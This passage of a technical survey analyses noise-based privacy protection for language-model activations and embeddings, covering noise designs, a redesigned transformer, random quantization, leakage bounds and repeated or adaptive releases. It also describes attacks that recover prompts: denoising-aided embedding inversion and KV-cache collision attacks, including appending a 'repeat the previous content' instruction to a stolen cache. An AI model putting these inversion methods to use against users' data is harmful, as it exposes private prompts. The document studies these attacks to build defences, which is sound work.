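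A calculation with Bell's figures for Mistral-7B suggests why the middle is empty. Isotropic noise harms the output through all 4,096 directions, but an observer needs only the direction that joins two prompts to tell them apart. The harm in nats is approximately ½σ² tr(F), where F is the Fisher information from the previous section. At layer 16, tr(F) is 8.49, and a typical distance between neighbouring prompts is 5.13. Noise of σ = 0.69 already does about 2 nats of harm, yet an observer can choose between two such prompts with 99.99% accuracy. At σ = 1.5, the formula gives about 9.6 nats, and the observer is still right 95.6% of the time.

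Bell's lower bound from the previous section is consistent with the 1,536 failures. Bell does not claim that the bound explains them, because the easily distinguished pair of activations it guarantees may not come from any two real prompts.

### The noise that defeated every observer

One design withstood every observer Bell tested. It gives coordinate i a noise variance of

2K/(d·F_ii),

where F_ii is the output's sensitivity to that coordinate, d is the number of coordinates and K is the task cost the designer accepts, in nats. Each coordinate contributes ½F_ii times its noise variance to the cost, which comes to K/d for every coordinate. A coordinate that hardly affects the output therefore gets a lot of noise, and none goes without. Bell proves that among covariances with independent noise in each coordinate, this *diagonal* design minimises the worst-case distinguishability for a given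 K.

At the largest setting Bell reports for all 32 layers, no observer found the right prompt more than 0.1% of the time. But that setting has K = 12.5d, or 9,600 nats for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small, and the quadratic formula is meaningless at that scale. In the threshold results, no setting combined moderate privacy with even 20% utility, so at this setting the noisy model must have agreed with the clean one on less than a fifth of the prompts.

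In many layers, much weaker noise was enough to keep the observer's success at or below 10%. For GPT-2 Small, the lower end of that range corresponds to a K of about 3.8 nats. When Bell compared designs at the same level of Rényi differential privacy, isotropic noise did better than the diagonal design under strict limits but worse under a loose one.

Bell also tested the noise against the prompt inverter mentioned earlier, a stronger attack that receives an activation for every token of the prompt. The inverter is a neural network with 57 million parameters, and Bell trained a separate copy for each kind of noise. The test used layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and 500 prompts of 32 tokens.

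| Noise | Prompts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Isotropic, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Diagonal, σ = 5 | 0% | 1.1% |

With isotropic noise, the share of exact recoveries understates how much leaks. More than three-quarters of the recovered prompts contained at least one error, but the attacker still recovered 95% of the words, which would usually be enough to tell the topic or the author's gender.

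The last two rows also use different amounts of noise. In the diagonal design, σ² is 2K/d, so the variance in each coordinate is 25/F_ii instead of 25. The sensitivities F_ii are usually small. They average about 0.002 for Mistral-7B, which would make the total variance of the diagonal noise at least 480 times as large. The table therefore shows that very strong noise stops this attack, not that the diagonal shape is better for the same loss in task performance.

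A company that wanted to shape its noise more finely would first have to estimate F, and Bell shows that such an estimate can easily overfit the prompts used to make it. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 128 directions accounted for about 99% of the sensitivity measured on 200 prompts, but the same directions accounted for only 5–7% on 200 new prompts.

### Redesigning the model

Since no noise covariance worked, Bell changed the network. The *split-memory transformer* divides each activation into a narrow trunk and a wide memory. The model computes its predictions from the trunk alone, and the memory can affect the trunk only through a small learned gate. The output is therefore sensitive mostly to changes in the trunk, so adding strong noise to the memory has little effect on the output.

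Bell measures the benefit of the best noise covariance as the factor by which it lowers the average squared separation-to-noise ratio between prompts, compared with isotropic noise that reduces task performance equally. For weak signals, leakage falls by the same factor. The factor was at most 9.3 in existing models, and between 1.1 and 1.3 in an ordinary 90-million-parameter GPT that Bell trained for comparison. In the version of the new model with a 64-number trunk, it was 20 to 33, and the settings for that version met both of Bell's moderate thresholds at three layers.

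Even without noise, the redesigned model predicted text much worse than the ordinary GPT, with a loss of 6.08 nats per token compared with 4.23. On average, it therefore assigned the correct next token a probability about 6.4 times lower. The utility threshold does not count this penalty, because it compares the noisy model with its own clean version. In models from 30 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, the penalty grew with model size, from 1.18 to 2.15 nats. The benefit also depended heavily on the random seed. Three otherwise identical training runs at 90 million parameters gave factors of 9.9, 16.5 and 32.4.

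### Random quantization in Qwen2.5-7B

Gaussian noise might also be the wrong choice. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares it with random rounding. A user's device turns each token into an embedding, adds noise and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest of the model. The server is the observer, and the noise is meant to protect each input token.

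The method first compresses the embedding to a thirty-second of its size, from 3,584 numbers to 112 for Qwen2.5-7B. It then replaces each number v with a random one. In the simplest version, the device sends +A with probability (A + v)/(2A) and −A otherwise, so the average is v. With v = 0.05 and A = 1, it sends +1 with probability 52.5%, which reveals little about v. An n-bit version sends the average of 2ⁿ − 1 such draws.

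Gu and colleagues matched the two methods by how many tokens an attacker could recover by looking up the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. On newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, Qwen2.5-7B had lower perplexity with their method, meaning it predicted the next token better. They show this result only in a plot.

The comparison does not show that random rounding beats Gaussian noise, because only their method compressed the embeddings, and compression matters a great deal. When they applied random rounding to another model, Llama3-8B, at the weakest privacy setting they report, perplexity was 13.3 with compressed embeddings and 262 with full-size ones. Random rounding does reliably save bandwidth, but their own theorem implies that its variance is never lower than that of Gaussian noise for vectors of the same size and the same approximate guarantee.

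They also measured how similar the generated text was to the original continuation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For Qwen2.5-7B on Wikipedia text, the score was 0.774 without noise, 0.602 with noise that let the attacker recover 2% of tokens, and 0.768 with noise that let the attacker recover 20%. Both scores with noise used a *soft prompt*, a set of vectors placed before the input to compensate for the noise, which they had trained on public web text. Training the soft prompt on the Wikipedia dataset itself raised these scores to 0.690 and 0.800. The second is higher than the score without noise, probably because the noiseless model had no such training.

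The formal guarantee is much weaker than these attack rates suggest. Gu and colleagues state it as a number μ, which means that two inputs are at least as hard to tell apart as two groups separated by μ times the noise. Limiting leakage to 0.01 nats for every balanced label requires μ ≈ 0.28. They report values of 20 to 60 for Llama3-8B, and at 20 the leakage cap is 2.3 nats, more than three times the label's entropy. The guarantee also covers only one token at a time. If 32 tokens all carried the same information about gender, the separation could grow by a factor of √32 ≈ 5.7.

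### A prompt and a label are different targets

A prompt chosen at random from Bell's 50,000 candidates has an entropy of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats, while a balanced binary label has ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The prompt and the label also need different protection, and protecting one does not guarantee that the other is protected.

Suppose the candidates are 25,000 biographies of women and 25,000 of men, and T reveals only gender. The observer then picks the right biography once in 25,000 attempts, well below the 0.1% rate that the diagonal design reached, but T still leaks the full 0.693 nats about gender.

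Suppose instead that the candidates form 25,000 pairs, each with one woman and one man with otherwise identical biographies. If T reveals the pair but not which member it describes, the observer finds the right biography half the time. This release barely counts as moderately private by Bell's measure, but it leaks nothing about gender.

The empty middle therefore does not rule out hiding a single label with an acceptable loss of performance. Prompts differ in many directions, so hiding them takes noise in all of them, but hiding a label in the pure-shift case takes noise in only one. Bell's measure of how much shaping helps then becomes tr(F)/(vᵀFv), where v points along δ. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, this ratio would be 4,096 for Mistral-7B, compared with at most 9.3 for whole prompts in existing models.

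For example, suppose a balanced label shifted Mistral's activations by 5.13, the typical distance between neighbouring prompts, in a direction of average sensitivity. By the quadratic formula, noise along that direction alone would meet a leakage limit of 0.01 nats while degrading task performance by about 0.34 nats, compared with about 1,400 nats for isotropic noise. If the label also left traces in other directions, the noise would have to cover them, and the degradation would fall between these two figures. None of these studies measured where in that range a real concept falls.

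## Does the bound hold when the noisy activation is used?

The bound on I(C;T) applies to one noisy vector, released once, to an observer who has nothing else from the same biography. In use, other programs process the vector, which does not weaken the bound. But transformers also keep copies of earlier activations, and recipients may request the same embedding again. These copies and repeated releases can reveal so much more about C that the bound is no longer useful.

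### Later layers, probes and denoisers

By the data processing inequality, the limit covers everything that a later layer, a probe or a text generator computes from T, provided that T is its only input that depends on the biography. It can therefore also use its own weights, random numbers and general knowledge of how people write biographies.

A denoiser, which estimates H from T, meets this condition. A probe trained on clean embeddings may do badly on noisy ones, so denoising can still help an attacker by raising the probe's accuracy toward the ceiling, but never above it.

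In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) attacked text embeddings protected by Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01, the level at which the Vec2Text attack of Morris and colleagues had largely failed. Their attacker can send its own texts to the encoder but gets back only noisy embeddings. Training a denoiser normally requires clean examples, but when the noise is Gaussian and its size is known, the attacker can instead train one to minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the denoiser's average error from noisy vectors alone. If the attacker doesn't know σ, ten requests for the same 768-dimensional embedding are enough to estimate it to within about 1%.

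Denoising also repairs Vec2Text's correction step, which compares the stolen embedding with the embedding of the current guess. When both contain independent noise, their difference has twice the noise variance, and the attack starts correcting for noise instead of meaning. Wang and colleagues denoise both embeddings before comparing them. The table shows how closely the reconstructions from GTR-base embeddings matched the original texts.

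| Attack | Embeddings attacked | Reconstruction (BLEU, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, trained on clean embeddings | Noisy | 13.5 |
| Vec2Text, trained on noisy embeddings | Noisy | 19.2 |
| With denoising | Noisy | 48.8 |
| Vec2Text, trained on clean embeddings | Clean | 62.5 |

This result is consistent with the data processing inequality. The denoiser received only noisy embeddings, so the information it used must have been in them, and the noise was far too weak to rule that out. For embeddings of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the log-determinant formula at σ = 0.01 allows up to 1,014 nats of information about the text. Identifying one sequence of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 332 nats. Under the clipping bound, limiting leakage about every balanced label to 0.01 nats would require noise about 700 times as large.

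With stronger noise, knowing about the noise may help an attacker very little. *SpliTEE* (2026), which uses differentially private noise to protect prompts, reports that an attacker who knew the noise mechanism did only slightly better than one who didn't. At ε = 1 (here ε is the differential-privacy parameter, written κ in the earlier sections, not the leakage limit), asking GPT-5.4 to repair the informed attacker's garbled reconstructions didn't meaningfully improve them. Failed attacks don't prove a bound, but these results are what we would expect if the noisy vectors contained little information about the prompts.

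### Paths around the noise

In a transformer, each token has its own activation at every layer. Each layer also computes a *key* and a *value* for each token. The key helps determine how much the value contributes to other tokens' activations. Language models store keys and values in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

Suppose the company adds noise to every token's activation after layer 16. Layers 17 and above compute their keys and values from noisy activations, so the bound covers them. But the cache also holds the keys and values from layers 1 to 16, which contain no noise. When the model generates the next word, the new token attends to these noiseless keys and values, so its activation after layer 16 contains fresh information about the biography. The company must therefore add noise to that activation too and count it as another release.

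An observer who obtains the cache itself can bypass the noise. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, report that operators of language models almost always store and transmit the cache unencrypted, because encrypting it would slow the model down too much. Their *collision attack* reconstructs the prompt one token at a time. The attacker runs candidate tokens through a copy of the model, compares the resulting cache entries with the stolen one, and keeps the token whose entry is unusually close. In another attack, the attacker appends to the stolen cache an instruction to repeat the previous content, then lets the model continue. Noise on a later activation would not stop either attack. Bell explicitly excludes the release of a full cache, so the results for single-layer activations do not cover this case.

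In some models, information can bypass the noise through attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes *cross-layer attention*, in which a layer reuses the keys and values of an earlier layer instead of computing its own. If the noise is added between the two layers, the later layer uses keys and values computed without it. *DepthGraft* (2026) describes designs in which every layer beyond a certain depth takes its keys and values from layers up to that depth. Noise added beyond that depth would not affect those keys and values. *HySparse* (2026) lists Gemma 3n and the Apple Foundation Model among the models that share keys and values across layers.

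The residual stream can also lead a designer to add too little noise. Suppose the company adds noise to the output of one layer, just before the model adds that output to the stream. The noise reaches the stream, but so does everything that earlier layers wrote there, so the company must measure the class separation in the sum. If the separation is 1 in the layer's output and 5 in the stream, in the same direction, it is 6 after the addition. Noise set for a separation of 1 and a limit of 0.01 nats then gives a cap of 0.27 nats, and the best probe can be right up to 80.3% of the time.

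A designer can check whether information bypasses the noise by replacing the noisy activation with a fixed vector and running the model on different biographies. If anything the observer receives still changes, some information bypasses the noise. Seeing no change across a few biographies is weaker evidence than tracing every connection in the model.

### Repeated releases

Suppose the company draws fresh noise each time someone requests a biography's embedding. After n requests, the recipient has

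Tᵢ = H + Nᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

The average of these vectors is H plus noise with variance σ²/n. The differences between them contain only noise, which is independent of the average, so the average holds everything the n vectors reveal about H. The SNR is therefore n times as high as for one release, and in the pure-shift case

I(C;T₁,…,Tₙ) ≤ ½ ln(1 + n·SNR).

For a balanced label and noise that the company set for 0.01 nats, this gives the following values.

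| Draws | SNR | Cap on leakage | Best accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0202 | 0.01 nats | 55.7% |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.092 nats | 67.3% |
| 100 | 2.02 | 0.55 nats | 92.2% |
| 1,000 | 20.2 | 1.53 nats | over 99.99% |

From the 149th draw on, the cap exceeds the label's entropy of 0.693 nats, so it no longer limits the leakage. If natural variation also hides gender, averaging the draws does not remove that variation, because they all share the same H. The leakage then rises towards I(C;H), which may be lower than the entropy.

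Choosing another measure of leakage does not avoid the problem. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) proves that when observations are independent given the secret, the mutual information approaches the secret's entropy exponentially fast, at a rate equal to the minimum Chernoff information, which measures how distinguishable the secret's values are. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) finds the same rate for several other measures. For two Gaussians at separation-to-noise ratio d, the Chernoff information is d²/8, or 0.0101 per draw in this example. After many draws, the observer's remaining uncertainty therefore falls by a factor of about e with every 99 additional draws.

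Leakage from different token positions adds up in the same way. If gender shifts the activations of 32 tokens equally and each gets its own noise, calibrated to a cap of 0.01 nats, the cap for all 32 together is 0.25 nats and the best possible accuracy is at most 78.9%. Natural variation may differ between tokens, and averaging over positions can remove that variation. Averaging the clean activations and adding noise only to the average makes this a single release.

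The simplest way to prevent repeated draws is to draw the noise once, store T and return the same vector for every request, so that a hundred copies leak no more than one. The company must not reuse the noise itself, however. If it added the same N to the old and revised versions of a biography, a recipient could subtract one release from the other and see exactly how the activation had changed. Looking up stored vectors by exact text can also fail, because adding a space to a biography may lead to a fresh draw of noise on nearly the same activation.

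A stored vector also helps when a second recipient should learn less than the first. The company can add the extra noise to T instead of H, so that even if the two recipients pool their vectors, they learn no more than the first could alone.

If the company can't avoid fresh draws, it has to decide in advance how many to allow. For n draws on the same activation, σ must be √n times as large as for one draw, so limiting total leakage to 0.01 nats over 100 draws requires noise of about 35 times the class separation. *PAC Privacy* proves a similar rule for the whole input, where n identical releases need noise at most √n times as large to keep the same bound.

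### What the observer already knows

Recipients may know other facts about the person, such as their profession. Let W now be one such fact. The relevant quantity is then I(C;T|W), the average information that T adds about gender for an observer who already knows W. It can be much larger than I(C;T).

In the extreme case, W and C are independent fair bits, and T = W ⊕ C is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. T is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for both women and men, so I(C;T) = 0. But anyone who also knows W can compute C = T ⊕ W, so I(C;T|W) = 0.693 nats.

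Gender can shift an embedding one way for nurses and the other way for surgeons. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with all four groups equally common. Women and men then have the same overall distribution, so W₂ is zero and the Wasserstein bound requires no noise. Among nurses alone, however, women and men are 2 units apart, and hiding gender from a recipient who knows the profession requires σ ≈ 7.0. The pure-shift cap avoids this problem because it was derived for an observer who already knows everything else about the biography, but it assumes that gender shifts every biography in the same way.

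He and colleagues found such hidden leakage in embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The embeddings had no added noise. Recipients were allowed to predict whether a patient had a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the X-ray showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Most patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung, so a score based on the diagnosis alone ranked a random image with a tube above a random image without one 88.6% of the time.

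After LEACE, the embeddings still revealed something beyond the diagnosis. An attacker who knew the diagnosis and compared only images that shared it ranked the image with the tube higher 77.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. An attacker who saw only the embeddings scored 80.4%, and an auditor who compared this with 88.6% would have missed the leak. In the celebrity photographs, the averages corresponding to the 77.1% were between 86% and 90% for the four image models.

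A version of LEACE that equalises the means separately within each diagnosis barely changed the attack's success, at 76.7%, but preserved the diagnosis much better for linear readouts. Another method subtracts from each embedding the average effect of its own attribute value. It *raised* a neural-network attacker's success within a diagnosis by 7 to 14 percentage points over the original embeddings, depending on the image model.

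A company that adds noise can allow for a known W by measuring W₂ within each profession and setting σ for the largest value, with ¼ in place of p(1−p). This covers only the facts the company thought of, and measuring the distance within small groups takes more data.

### Adaptive questions

Earlier releases are also something the observer knows. By the chain rule,

I(C;T₁,T₂) = I(C;T₁) + I(C;T₂|T₁).

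Keeping I(C;T₁) and I(C;T₂) small does not limit the last term. *PAC Privacy* therefore warns that several releases together can leak more than the sum of their separate leakages. Its Gaussian upper bounds can still be summed to bound the total leakage if the company fixes the releases in advance.

In an interactive service, users can choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Suppose a secret has 1,000 equally likely values and earlier answers have narrowed it down to two. The user asks a question whose answer is 1 for one of the two and 0 for every other value. Over all 1,000 values, the answer has a variance of only 0.001, so the PAC-privacy formula for a limit of 0.01 nats gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. With that noise added, the user can still tell the two remaining values apart with 98.7% accuracy.

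Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, solve this by tracking what the user could have learned. After each answer, their algorithm uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every possible secret, then sets the next noise level from these probabilities. In the example, the variance is now ¼ and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5. They prove that if each answer has its own leakage limit b_t, the total leakage is at most the sum of these limits, even when an adversary chooses the questions. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies the same rule to database queries.

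Zhu and colleagues protect a classifier's training set rather than a concept label. They train 128 models on different halves of the data, use one of them to answer questions, and add noise according to how much the models' predictions differ. On CIFAR-10, this gave 87.79% accuracy with a limit of 2⁻³² nats per answer. At this limit, an attacker guessing whether a given image was in the training set can be right at most 51.08% of the time after a million answers, compared with 50% by chance. With a limit of 2⁻⁸ nats (about 0.004), the attacker can be right at most 54.4% of the time after one answer and 91.0% after 100.

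For a binary concept C in the pure-shift case, the company doesn't need to track what an observer has learned, because the variance of C is at most ¼ regardless. If the company sets the noise using ¼ in place of p(1−p), each further release stays within its own limit, as long as the noise is fresh and the class separation is no larger than assumed. The total leakage is then at most the sum of the limits, even if recipients choose which layer's activation to request next.

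Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, extend the method of Zhu and colleagues to generated text, where every token is a release and becomes part of the next query. With a limit of b nats per token, T tokens leak at most bT nats about the training set. They add the noise to an internal vector of votes, and users see only the winning token, which reveals no more than the noisy vector by the data processing inequality. On GPT-2 Small, they estimate that the actual leakage is about 17% of the summed limit, so the sum can considerably overestimate leakage.

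They also planted test sentences in the training data and made some of the models memorise them. At one privacy level, an attacker could not tell whether the model in use had trained on a given sentence, yet the system still produced that sentence equally often whether or not it had. A bound on leakage about one secret does not hide other information, just as a cap on leakage about gender does not stop an embedding from revealing a person's profession or name.

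### Rare inputs and limits on every pair

Mutual information is an average, even when the company accounts for side information and earlier releases. A limit of 0.01 nats still allows an observer to be certain about 1% of biographies, or 10,000 people in a release of a million. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* also considers *pointwise* leakage, which has a separate value for each possible output. For mutual information, this value is the KL divergence between the observer's beliefs after and before seeing that output, so it would show which cases are exposed even when the average is low.

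The company can protect unusual biographies by clipping activations at radius r, which limits the separation between *every* pair of activations instead of an average over pairs. With σ ≈ 7.0r, an observer who has narrowed a biography down to two equally likely activations can pick the right one at most 55.7% of the time, however unusual either of them is.

A limit on every pair of activations also holds given side information, because the activations of female and male nurses lie in the same ball as everyone else's. For any side information W that depends on the biography but not on the noise, I(C;T|W) is at most ½ ln(1 + r²/σ²), or 0.01 nats at this noise level. The same limit applies after earlier releases with independent noise, so n releases leak at most n × 0.01 nats, even if a user chooses them adaptively. This guarantee requires more noise, since σ was 212 with clipping and 3.5 with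 the distance between classes in the earlier comparison of calibration methods.

If two equally likely activations are 2r apart and σ ≈ 7.0r, an unlucky noise draw will still move the odds beyond 70:30 in about 3 of every 1,000 releases. A company that needs a limit for every release has to use noise with a bounded density ratio, such as the Laplace noise in the Wasserstein mechanism.
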